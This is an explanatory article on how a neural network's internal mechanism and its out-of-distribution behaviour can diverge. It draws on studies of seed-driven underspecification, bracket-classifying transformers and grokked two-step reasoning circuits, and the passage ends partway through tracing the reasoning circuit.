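# When a neural network's internal mechanism and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs come apart

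## Mechanism, behaviour and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match the right answers on a collection of examples. Nobody writes down how the trained network gets its answers, so interpretability researchers try to work this out by examining its internals. They usually look for a mechanism, which is the computation that produces the output, described as parts and their causal roles. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal.

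Researchers mostly study a network on in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data, whether or not those exact inputs appeared in training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from the training data in a specified, systematic way. For example, they may be longer strings or larger mazes. The difference needs to be specified because a network that handles longer strings may still fail on reworded ones.

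Many of the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or single symbols such as a bracket) and assigns each token a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. The numbers the network produces while processing an input are called its activations. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

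Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For the token at position i, a head computes a share A(i, j) for every position j it can draw on. The shares add up to 1, and the head combines information from those positions in those proportions. Some heads draw mostly on the previous token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measures this by averaging A(i, i−1) over all positions from the second onwards, so a score near 1 means the head takes nearly everything from the previous token. Trott notes that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head is for. Sharkey and colleagues add that attention patterns often mislead, and that single heads, like single neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things.

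### Two bits, four rules

Suppose a network takes two bits and returns one, and its training data contain only (0,0) with the answer 0 and (1,1) with the answer 1. A rule here is an input-output function, stated without saying how the network computes it. The network could learn any of four rules that fit the data: "copy the first bit", "copy the second bit", AND and OR. No other rule fits, because the data leave open only the answers to (0,1) and (1,0).

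The smallest network for this task multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the products, and returns 1 if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | w₁ | w₂ | t | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy first bit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy second bit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

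On (0,0) the sum is 0, and on (1,1) it is w₁ + w₂, so every setting with 0 ≤ t < w₁ + w₂ scores 100% in training. A fresh ID test set can't distinguish these settings, because it too can contain only (0,0) and (1,1). The data constrain only the sum of the weights, but the output on the unseen input (1,0) depends on how w₁ compares with t, and the output on (0,1) depends on how w₂ compares with t.

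The starting weights and the length of training determine which function the network learns. During training, a smooth curve replaces the hard threshold, and gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Here the two inputs are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. With t fixed at 0.5, starting weights of 0.6 and −0.4 that each rise by 0.3 become 0.9 and −0.1, and the network copies the first bit. If the starting weights are swapped, it copies the second. If both weights start at 0.1, the same rise brings them to 0.4, and the network computes AND. If training continues until both reach 0.6, it computes OR, with perfect training accuracy before and after the change. A random number generator produces the starting weights, and the seed is the number that fixes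 its draws and often the order of the training examples too.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied the general problem, in which training never covers part of the domain of a Boolean function. One of their examples has two bits that are always equal. They write bits as −1 and +1 and expand each function into products of bits, so "copy the first bit" is x₁ and AND is (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − 1)/2. They proved that training favours the fit with the least mass on high-degree products for three simple kinds of network, and saw the same tendency in some transformers. In the two-bit case, their criterion selects the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 rather than any of the four rules. This average is 0 on both unseen inputs, exactly between the two answers. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization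 on the Unseen*, found that the tendency can disappear when inputs take more than two values and are given as plain integers.

### Looking inside

Different weights can also compute the same rule. Here is a second network that copies the first bit, this time through two intermediate units:

- h₁ is 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and 0 otherwise
- h₂ is 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- the output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

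The first unit switches on for (1,1) and the second for (1,0). On all four inputs, the network's outputs match the top row of the table. But the network in the table gives the second bit a weight of zero, while this network uses it in both units. No input-output test on the four pairs can distinguish the two networks, so a researcher has to look inside the network to find its mechanism. The three standard tools for this all work on this example, but they all give wrong results if the researcher uses only the training inputs.

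A probe is a small model that learns to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. One trained to read the second bit from h₁ scores 100% on (0,0) and (1,1), where h₁ and the second bit coincide. But it is wrong on (0,1), and the network's answer does not depend on the second bit. Some probes are also powerful enough to map even random activations to the right labels, so van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) penalise complexity when training theirs in *PolyPythias*.

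Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see how the output changes. Setting h₂ to 0 changes nothing on the training inputs, because h₂ is 0 on both. Setting h₁ to 0 makes the answer to (1,1) wrong. These results suggest that h₁ and its connections form the circuit, the part of the network that produces its output. This circuit agrees with the full network on both training inputs, but it computes AND, while the full network copies the first bit.

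An interchange intervention is a stricter test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it as running the network on a base input while fixing some activations at the values they would take on a different, source input. The researcher expresses a hypothesis about the network as a simple causal model, and the corresponding swap in that model should produce the same output. If interventions on the model and the network always have matching effects, the model is a causal abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the outputs agree.

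One hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first bit and the output copies h₁. With base (0,0) and source (1,1), h₁ takes its value from the source and becomes 1, and so does the output, as predicted. The prediction holds for all four pairings of the two training inputs, an accuracy of 100%. When (0,1) and (1,0) are also used as bases and sources, it holds for only 11 of the 16 pairings. The source (1,0) causes the most errors, because its first bit is 1 but its h₁ is 0.

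Even when a network is trained on every possible input, its mechanism can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when two bits differ. They enumerated its possible circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly when run alone. Each had on average more than 500 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments with the activations, including some for each algorithm. Missing inputs cannot have caused this ambiguity, because the training data covered all four combinations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that more demanding training rules some out. Méloux and colleagues discuss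 accepting any explanation that predicts well. This is reasonable but incomplete for a network with too many inputs to enumerate, because it doesn't specify which inputs the predictions have to cover.

### How the two come apart

Mechanism and behaviour can separate in at least four ways:

- Networks with the same training behaviour can differ on OOD inputs, as the four rules do on (0,1) and (1,0).
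- An internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. Imagine that networks which copy the first bit also tend to grow a spare unit that tracks that bit and feeds into nothing. The spare unit tells an observer which rule to expect, and ablating it has no effect. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a real relative of this among 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets.
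- A correct circuit can fail on new inputs. With weights 1 and 0 and a threshold of 0.5, a network reads the first bit and ignores the second. That description stays true if the bits arrive as 0 and 0.4 instead of 0 and 1, but the output is now always 0.
- An explanation can match the network only on familiar data, as the AND circuit matched a network that copies the first bit.

The network fails on the fainter bits even though the explanation of it is correct, while the AND circuit works correctly and its explanation is wrong. A drop in a score on new inputs is not enough alone to tell which of these has happened. Whether the network with the fainter bits has "learned" to copy depends on which of several competing definitions of "learned" is used.

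### Seeds and underspecification

Evidence that language models with equal test scores can follow different rules goes back at least to McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They further trained (fine-tuned) BERT, an early transformer language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another, using a dataset called MNLI. They did this 100 times, varying only the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On new in-distribution sentence pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

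The OOD test used sentence pairs on which a heuristic, a simple rule that works on some inputs without being the intended one, gives the wrong answer. The heuristic here is that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. It wrongly predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps of this kind, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On passive sentences where the heuristic also fails, every copy scored between 0% and 4%. The seed therefore affected accuracy much more on swaps than on passives. The difference between the copies also shows in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the copies that used syntax and those that relied on word overlap in separate basins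 of the loss landscape, or valleys of low training error.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They varied choices that do not affect in-distribution performance, such as the seed, and then ran stress tests, which evaluate predictors on particular subgroups, on shifted data, or on matched inputs that differ in one respect. Predictors that had seemed interchangeable performed differently on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and risk prediction from health records.

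D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. We would expect every retrained copy of that network to share the defect. Under underspecification, several rules fit the training data equally well, and retrained copies differ in which one they learn. This is more of a problem for interpretability, because a mechanism found in one copy may be missing from another.

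McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT, whereas Van der Wal and colleagues varied the seed from the start of pretraining, with ten runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was largely stable, and only two runs stood out as abnormal, but agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from small models guessing on hard questions, and the benchmarks do not differ from the training data in any stated way, so this is weaker evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs than the BERT result. Trott, working with the same family of seeds, found that attention heads that draw on the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training each time, but their position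 in the network varied considerably more.

Some evidence suggests that the variation between seeds fades as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next token. Larger models converged again late in training, but smaller ones never did. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data is the same. Both findings can be true, since models may agree closely on ordinary text and still differ on harder questions.

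Yang and Park (2026) most directly link seed, internal state and OOD behaviour in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers, identical except for the seed, on statements about geometric relations between 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text never gave the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities, using only examples in which all four cities lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere. The OOD test mixed the two groups. Final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band and median ID accuracy was 0.89, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

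Yang and Park then trained a poor model to imitate the outputs of one of the best. The two agreed more closely on ordinary text, but after fine-tuning the poor model still scored about 0.07 on mixed examples. When they instead trained poor models to match the good model's activations at the fifth layer, two of them reached 0.28 and 0.27. In a separate version of the set-up, supplying the true coordinates raised the score from 0.17 to 0.90, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. The good model's advantage on mixed examples lay in its activations, and imitating its outputs on familiar text did not transfer that advantage.

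The public Pythia seeds show a similar spread in scores on questions that require combining two separately trained facts, from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. Matching activations in the deep layers helped there too. Yang and Park could not find a measurement of a pretrained model that reliably predicts how it will turn out. Their best attempt, a probe applied before any fine-tuning, placed only 7 of the 15 best synthetic models in its top tenth.

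## Classifying brackets: attention patterns that predict a rule without carrying it out

Li and colleagues predicted behaviour more successfully than Yang and Park, with much smaller transformers and the simpler task of labelling strings of brackets True or False. They could usually tell which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings by examining its attention on familiar ones. But some of the attention patterns associated with a rule worked against it. In an earlier workshop version of the study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) used the bracket task to question whether causal intervention is the only basis for explaining what a model does.

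### Two rules and the strings that separate them

For a string of n brackets, o(j) is the number of opening brackets among the first j, and c(j) is the number of closing ones.

- EQUAL-COUNT is True if o(n) = c(n).
- NESTED is True if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The depth at position j is d(j) = o(j) − c(j). NESTED requires that the depth never fall below zero and that it end at zero. This is the ordinary sense of balanced brackets, in which every closing bracket closes an earlier opening one.

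The string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets, so EQUAL-COUNT labels it True. Its depths are as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The depth is −1 at the third position because that bracket has nothing to close, so NESTED labels the string False. Any string that NESTED labels True is also True under the other rule, because NESTED includes the counting condition.

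Every string satisfies both rules, neither rule, or EQUAL-COUNT alone. Li and colleagues trained their networks only on the first two groups, in equal numbers, so both rules fit the training data perfectly. They used 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets and showed each one five times. The OOD test was 1,000 strings from the third group, all of which EQUAL-COUNT accepts and NESTED rejects. They scored answers against NESTED, so a network that rejected every test string had an OOD accuracy of 100%, and one that accepted every string had 0%. A score of 0% doesn't mean that a network failed to learn the task, because nothing in the training data favoured NESTED.

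The three groups cover all possible strings, so the ID and OOD scores together nearly determine a network's input-output function up to the tested length. Few OOD tests are this complete, but even these scores don't determine how the network computes the function.

### What 270 networks learned

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four), and the strength of weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01). Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that do little to reduce the training error tend to end up near zero. The team trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations, using five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out ID strings.

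Their OOD behaviour varied from one extreme to the other. The table counts the networks that came closest to a recognisable rule. It includes a third rule, FIRST-SYMBOL, which accepts any string that begins with an opening bracket.

| Layers | Networks | OOD accuracy exactly 0% | OOD accuracy at least 90% | FIRST-SYMBOL on OOD strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
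| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

Li and colleagues plotted the networks, placing those with similar OOD outputs close together, and saw three clusters: EQUAL-COUNT, NESTED and FIRST-SYMBOL. They take this to support the view that following a rule is a matter of kind, not degree. The counts fit that view less well than the plot does. More than half of the networks fall in none of the last three columns, and only three of the 270 rejected every OOD string, so "NESTED" here mostly means a strong tendency to reject them.

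Depth and weight decay had the largest effects. One-layer networks never learned NESTED, and two-layer networks leaned towards it more than three-layer ones. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards EQUAL-COUNT but two-layer networks towards NESTED, so it doesn't consistently favour the rule that looks simpler. The number of heads per layer had no detectable effect. Seeds mattered a good deal. In the most extreme comparisons, changing only the initial weights or only the data order moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. The team also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, and all of them scored above 60%.

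NESTED usually took longer to appear, often emerging long after a network had mastered the ID strings. This is a form of grokking, in which a network starts to answer correctly on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Here the late change affected only OOD strings, so someone watching the ID score would have missed it.

### A heuristic visible only on unfamiliar strings

About 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket, so a network that follows FIRST-SYMBOL scores about 55%. The networks in this cluster gave nearly identical answers. The cluster consisted of 18 of the 30 networks with one layer and no weight decay, although Li and colleagues earlier counted 12.

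On ID strings, the FIRST-SYMBOL heuristic alone would score about 75%, while these networks scored above 99%. The heuristic falls short because half of the strings that satisfy neither rule begin with an opening bracket, as every nested string does. Li and colleagues suggest that a first-symbol circuit forms early in training and that the network later learns to suppress it on ID strings but not on OOD ones. They call such a leftover circuit vestigial.

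They have two pieces of evidence. First, earlier research suggested that weight decay removes leftover circuits, and the heuristic never survived in one-layer networks trained with weight decay. Second, many one-layer networks that ended up following EQUAL-COUNT had OOD accuracy near 55% earlier in training. The team could check individual answers at only five saved points in training, but at those points one-layer networks scoring between 54% and 56% almost always followed the first symbol. Two- and three-layer networks passed through the same range without following the first symbol, so the score alone is poor evidence that a network does so.

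*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) starts from the observation that networks trained from small initial weights first learn the directions that explain most of the variation in the data. An early first-symbol phase would fit this more general tendency, since checking one bracket is simple and, in this task, rules out half of the negative examples.

A single rule could also explain the behaviour without any suppression: "the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one". This rule accepts every nested string and rejects every string with unequal counts, so it is perfect on ID data. All OOD strings have equal counts, so on those strings the rule reduces to a check of the first bracket. A network that always applied this rule would therefore behave just like the FIRST-SYMBOL cluster. The check could still be a leftover, because weight decay could remove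 it without changing any answer on ID strings, but the network would not need to switch it off for familiar inputs. The evidence for a vestigial circuit is behavioural, so choosing between the two accounts would require locating the circuit and intervening on it.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) carried out interventions of this kind on language models. Throughout training, they tested Pythia models on prompts that mention Mary once and John twice and end with John giving a drink to someone, who should be Mary. Early in training, the models came to prefer John. At its lowest point, the 160-million-weight model preferred Mary on only 32% of prompts, even though its general text prediction kept improving. They found attention heads that copied the repeated name and showed that neutralising these heads' contribution strengthened the preference for Mary. A head that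 suppresses the repeated name became effective later in training.

They also replaced the activations at the second mention of John with random ones. This raised the model's score for Mary relative to John by 0.92 at the low point, but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. The activations at that position had gone from harmful to necessary, so a circuit found in a finished model may explain little of its earlier behaviour. This supports the general idea that later computations can counter early ones, but it doesn't establish that the bracket networks contain such a pair.

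### Heads that track depth

Each bracket network outputs its answer at a special token that marks the end of the string. Li and colleagues therefore examined a(j), the share of each head's attention at that token that goes to bracket j. A head favours negative depth on a string if, for some threshold t > 0, a(j) ≥ t exactly when d(j) < 0. It favours non-negative depth if, for some t > 0, a(j) ≥ t exactly when d(j) ≥ 0.

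Suppose that on `())(()` a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the third bracket, 0.1 to each of the other five, and the remaining 0.2 to the start and end tokens. With t = 0.2, this head favours negative depth. The definition is strict, because a single bracket on the wrong side of the threshold breaks the pattern for that string.

A hierarchical head shows one of these patterns on at least 80% of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths. Almost all such heads are of two kinds:

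- A negative-depth detector consistently favours negative depth.
- A sign-matching head favours negative depth if the string ends at a negative depth, and non-negative depth otherwise.

The string `())(()` ends at depth zero, so a negative-depth detector gives the most weight to the third bracket, which violates NESTED, while a sign-matching head gives that bracket the least weight.

Hierarchical heads never appeared in the first layer of any network, presumably because depth is a running total and a head can single out negative depths only if an earlier layer has computed them. The same constraint may explain why one-layer networks never learned NESTED. Among networks with hierarchical heads on ID strings, 81% had only the sign-matching kind, 9% had only negative-depth detectors and 8% had both.

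On OOD strings, a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings became negative-depth detectors, but Li and colleagues saw no negative-depth detector switch to favouring non-negative depth. Of the heads that were hierarchical on ID strings, 23% were not hierarchical on OOD strings.

The first of these changes is less surprising given how the data were built. An ID string whose depth is negative at some point cannot be nested, so it must fail both rules. Its counts are therefore unequal, and it ends at a depth above or below zero. Every OOD string ends at exactly zero. The ID strings show what a sign-matching head does after a positive or a negative ending, but not which of those patterns it will show at zero. The definition groups zero with the positive endings, but a quarter of the heads in effect grouped it with the negative ones. As with the two bits, the ID data fit more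 than one description of the component.

### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

Networks that track depth on ID strings, where counting alone would be enough, usually follow NESTED on OOD strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on ID strings scored above 50% on the OOD test. For comparison, the published numbers imply that roughly 70% of all 180 networks scored above that mark. The absence of a hierarchical head is much less informative. Only 68% of the networks that passed 50% had one, and a little under half of the networks without one also passed.

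The heads might also just reflect the training settings, since depth and weight decay affect both the heads and the rule. A further test addressed this by predicting the rule in networks not used to fit the predictor. The table gives the probability that each predictor ranks a randomly chosen NESTED network above a randomly chosen network of another type (0.5 is chance).

| Predictor | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
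|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads on ID strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics on ID strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the fitting data included a network's combination of depth and weight decay, these settings alone predicted its rule best. When the combination was missing, predictions from the settings fell almost to chance, but the attention patterns still helped predict the rule. The second case matters more because interpretability is most useful when nobody has already tested similar networks.

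The statistics in the middle row include the size of the largest attention weight and how far along the string the attention is centred. None of them refers to bracket depth, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. So the ID attention patterns contain information about the OOD rule, but this result doesn't show that the information comes from depth-tracking. The advantage of the hierarchical heads is that a researcher can say in advance which rule they should be associated with, and why.

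The study's second population is 79 six-layer transformers that turn English statements into questions. They differ essentially only in their seeds, which almost entirely removes the problem of training settings. In every training example, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For an OOD statement such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the main-clause rule produces a question beginning with "Does", while the first-auxiliary rule produces one beginning with "Doesn't".

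In 59 of these networks, at least one head in the first three layers gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main-clause auxiliary on most ID sentences. Among those 59 networks, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on OOD sentences, compared with about two thirds of the whole population. The ranking score was 0.76. The signal is modest, but differences in training settings cannot explain it.

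Both results depend on having many networks with known OOD behaviour and a short list of candidate rules, which a developer with one large language model lacks. Li and colleagues still defend prediction as a goal in itself. They take the instrumentalist view that a description can be good because it predicts well, whether or not it identifies the causes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that features with a distinctive causal role were the most robust predictors of correct answers in language models. The next step is to check whether the hierarchical heads have such a role.

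### Flattening the attention

Li and colleagues used an ablation that makes every head attend equally to all the tokens it can access, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This removes any tendency to favour negative or non-negative depths, but it doesn't make NESTED impossible to compute.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a two-layer construction that shows why. In the first layer, each position attends equally to all the brackets so far. If opening brackets count as +1 and closing ones as −1, the average at position j is d(j)/j, which has the same sign as the depth d(j). For `())(()` the averages are 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. The layer then turns each negative value into an error flag, giving 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. A head in the second layer averages the flags, again with equal attention, and gets 1/6. Any value above zero means the string is not nested.

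Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved a related result in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, for transformers that predict the next bracket in strings with several bracket types. Uniform attention in the second layer can be enough for optimal predictions, under certain assumptions about the first. The networks they trained also reached high accuracy, usually without developing the attention pattern that a textbook algorithm would suggest. A network can therefore follow NESTED without a hierarchical head, which helps to explain why so many did.

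Flattening made networks with negative-depth detectors on OOD strings less accurate on those strings, as one would expect if the detectors help to carry out NESTED, but it made networks with sign-matching heads on OOD strings more accurate. Going by the definitions, this may be because a sign-matching head gives little attention to the third bracket of `())(()`, the only evidence that the string is not nested, and flattening gives that bracket an equal share. This explanation is plausible, but the ablation doesn't test it directly, because it also changes every other attention pattern in the network.

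The opposite effects appear only when one sorts the heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by behaviour on ID strings instead, flattening tended to reduce OOD accuracy for both kinds. One likely reason is the change of role described above, since some heads that match signs on familiar strings detect negative depths on unfamiliar ones. The paper's most striking claim, that sign-matching heads are associated with NESTED yet appear to hinder it, therefore applies only to heads identified on OOD strings. The heads that a researcher can identify in advance, on ID strings, are a mixture, with no way to tell whether a given head will help or hinder.

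In the question-formation networks, flattening the heads that had predicted the main-clause rule changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left ID accuracy perfect. A pattern that predicts a rule may therefore support it, work against it or have no measurable effect on it. The reversal in the bracket networks shows that a pattern can work against the rule it predicts, but not that this is common.

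### Why the ablation looked harmless on familiar strings

Flattening all the attention in the bracket networks reduced accuracy on in-distribution strings by only about half a percentage point on average. Across networks, the size of this effect only weakly predicted the effect on out-of-distribution strings (correlation 0.24). A researcher who ran the ablation only on in-distribution strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

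The study's favoured explanation is redundancy. When ablation removes a mechanism, backup circuits may take over on in-distribution (ID) strings but may fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that a test comparing outputs with and without a component can miss a real cause, because if either of two causes is enough to produce an effect, removing one changes nothing.

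A simpler explanation may lie in the task. Comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets is enough to classify every ID string, and uniform attention is well suited to counting. Once its attention is flattened, a network that normally tracks depth could fall back on the count and lose almost no accuracy on ID strings, but the count would not help it with NESTED on OOD strings. The correlation is also weak partly because ID accuracy barely varies, with nearly every network close to 99%. The gap between a network's scores for True and False would be a more sensitive measure, because it can shrink a lot before any answer changes.

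This makes the low correlation weaker evidence for hidden backup circuits than it might seem, but the in-distribution ablation is still poor evidence about out-of-distribution behaviour.

### What the ablation shows about a single head

Flattening every head at once tests the attention patterns of a whole network. In a two-layer network with four heads per layer, it changes all eight heads together. If the network then improves, the harm may have come from the sign-matching head or from another head that tends to occur alongside it. Li and colleagues chose this ablation so that they could treat all networks alike, since networks contain different numbers of hierarchical heads. As a result, the evidence linking the effect to a particular kind of head is correlational, because it comes from comparing groups of networks whose heads were not randomly assigned.

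The team therefore repeated the test one head at a time. The pattern was the same but weaker. Flattening a single negative-depth detector tended to reduce OOD accuracy, while flattening a single sign-matching head tended to increase it. The result was the same when they replaced a head's attention with its average pattern over the OOD strings instead of an even spread. This is much better evidence about individual heads, but the plotted results show only the head in each network whose removal changed OOD accuracy most. They therefore show that sign-matching heads with a large effect are usually harmful, but not what a typical sign-matching head does.

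A result for one attention head depends on the other heads in the network. Nam et al. (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fitted adjustable gates to the attention heads of Llama 3 language models and sorted the heads into those that help a task, those that interfere with it and those that make no difference. They found that a head's role depended on its interactions with other heads, and that a model could contain several small groups of heads, each sufficient for the task. If the bracket networks are similar, "this head suppresses NESTED" means that the head does so in one network, when the other heads are working normally and the string ends at depth zero.

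### Side effect or malfunction

Sign-matching heads are probably not leftovers from early training, although the first-symbol check may be. Networks trained with weight decay have these heads more often, and weight decay should remove leftovers. Li and colleagues conjecture that the heads may be a side effect of learning NESTED, or may do something useful on ID strings and malfunction on OOD ones. They compare the first possibility to spandrels, the term in evolutionary biology for by-products of other traits.

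The effect of weight decay seems to be slight evidence for malfunction. Weight decay pushes a head's learned weights towards zero, where its attention would be uniform. If the head still has a distinctive pattern after training, that suggests the pattern reduces the training error. But a side effect could also survive if it depended on weights that the network needs for something else.

Several experiments could distinguish between the conjectures. One is to flatten a single sign-matching head on ID strings and measure the gap between the scores for True and False, first with the rest of the network intact and then with the other heads flattened so that they cannot compensate. The gap should shrink in at least one of these conditions if the head normally helps the network classify strings, but should change little in both if the head is a side effect.

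An interchange intervention would test how the later parts of the network use the head's output. The researcher would run the network on an OOD string but replace the sign-matching head's output with the one it produces on an ID string that ends below zero, where it attends more to brackets at negative depth. If the malfunction account is right, this should push the answer towards False, because the network would receive the signal it learned to use for such strings. A control would use the head's output from another string that ends at zero, to check that replacing the output doesn't have the same effect by itself.

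The order in which the heads and the rule appear during training would also help tell these explanations apart. A head that is useful on ID strings could appear while ID accuracy is still rising, before the network settles on NESTED, whereas a by-product of NESTED should appear with the rule or after it. Five saved points per network are too few to see this reliably, but the original set of networks took only about 25 hours to train on a single H100 GPU, so retraining them with more frequent saves would be practical.

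## Two-step reasoning: a working circuit that fails on unpractised facts

In the bracket networks, attention patterns predicted a rule but did not reliably help carry it out. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) provides much better causal evidence for a circuit that small transformers use to combine two facts. The circuit handles new combinations of some facts almost perfectly but fails on every combination of others, although the networks can recall all the facts individually.

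### Atomic and inferred facts

An atomic fact links two entities by a relation, as in "Ada's spouse is Ben" or "Ben was born in Chile". Together, these two facts imply an inferred fact, "Ada's spouse was born in Chile". The network receives three tokens (Ada, spouse, born-in) and must output Chile in a single pass, without first writing down "Ben". In symbols, (h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) imply (h, r₁, r₂, t), where h is the head entity (Ada), b the bridge entity (Ben) and t the tail entity (Chile).

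Wang and colleagues generated the facts at random, so a network could not guess them from general knowledge. They used 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 atomic facts, and divided these into two groups:

- Practised facts (95%) appeared in training both alone and as steps in inferred facts.
- Unpractised facts (5%) appeared in training only alone.

The ID test used new inferences from practised facts. The OOD test used inferences in which both facts were unpractised. The OOD inputs have the same format and vocabulary as the training data, and differ only in that training never used their facts in an inference.

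### Composition fails where comparison succeeds

In the main experiment, training included about 274,000 inferred facts, 7.2 for every practised fact. An eight-layer transformer fitted over 99% of the training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on the ID test had not passed 9.2% by then. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed improvement is called grokking, which earlier work had studied mostly in tasks such as modular addition.

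Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps. Adding entities or using networks of up to 36 layers did not help. The proportion of inferred facts in the training data affected how quickly the network grokked, but the total amount of data did not. With 18 inferred facts per practised fact, in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training data.

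The team also trained networks to compare two entities. The atomic facts give values, such as Ada's age and Ben's age, and the inferred fact states whether Ada is younger, older or the same age. One atomic fact in ten was unpractised. The networks again needed grokking, but this time they also succeeded on the OOD test. So transformers can reason with unpractised facts in some tasks, and the failure on composition needs a more specific explanation.

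### Tracing the circuit

Wang and colleagues used two methods to examine the composition network on 300 of its training examples. The logit lens passes an intermediate activation through the network's final output step to show which token the network would produce if the computation stopped at that point. Causal tracing is a form of interchange intervention in which the source input differs from the original by one token, for example "boss" instead of "spouse", and has a different answer. The causal strength of an activation is the proportion of examples in which swapping it changes the prediction. This test is lenient because any change counts, whether or not a causal model would predict the new answer.

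After grokking, the circuit works as follows:

- At the "spouse" position, the layers up to layer 5 retrieve the first fact, and the activation at layer 5 encodes Ben.
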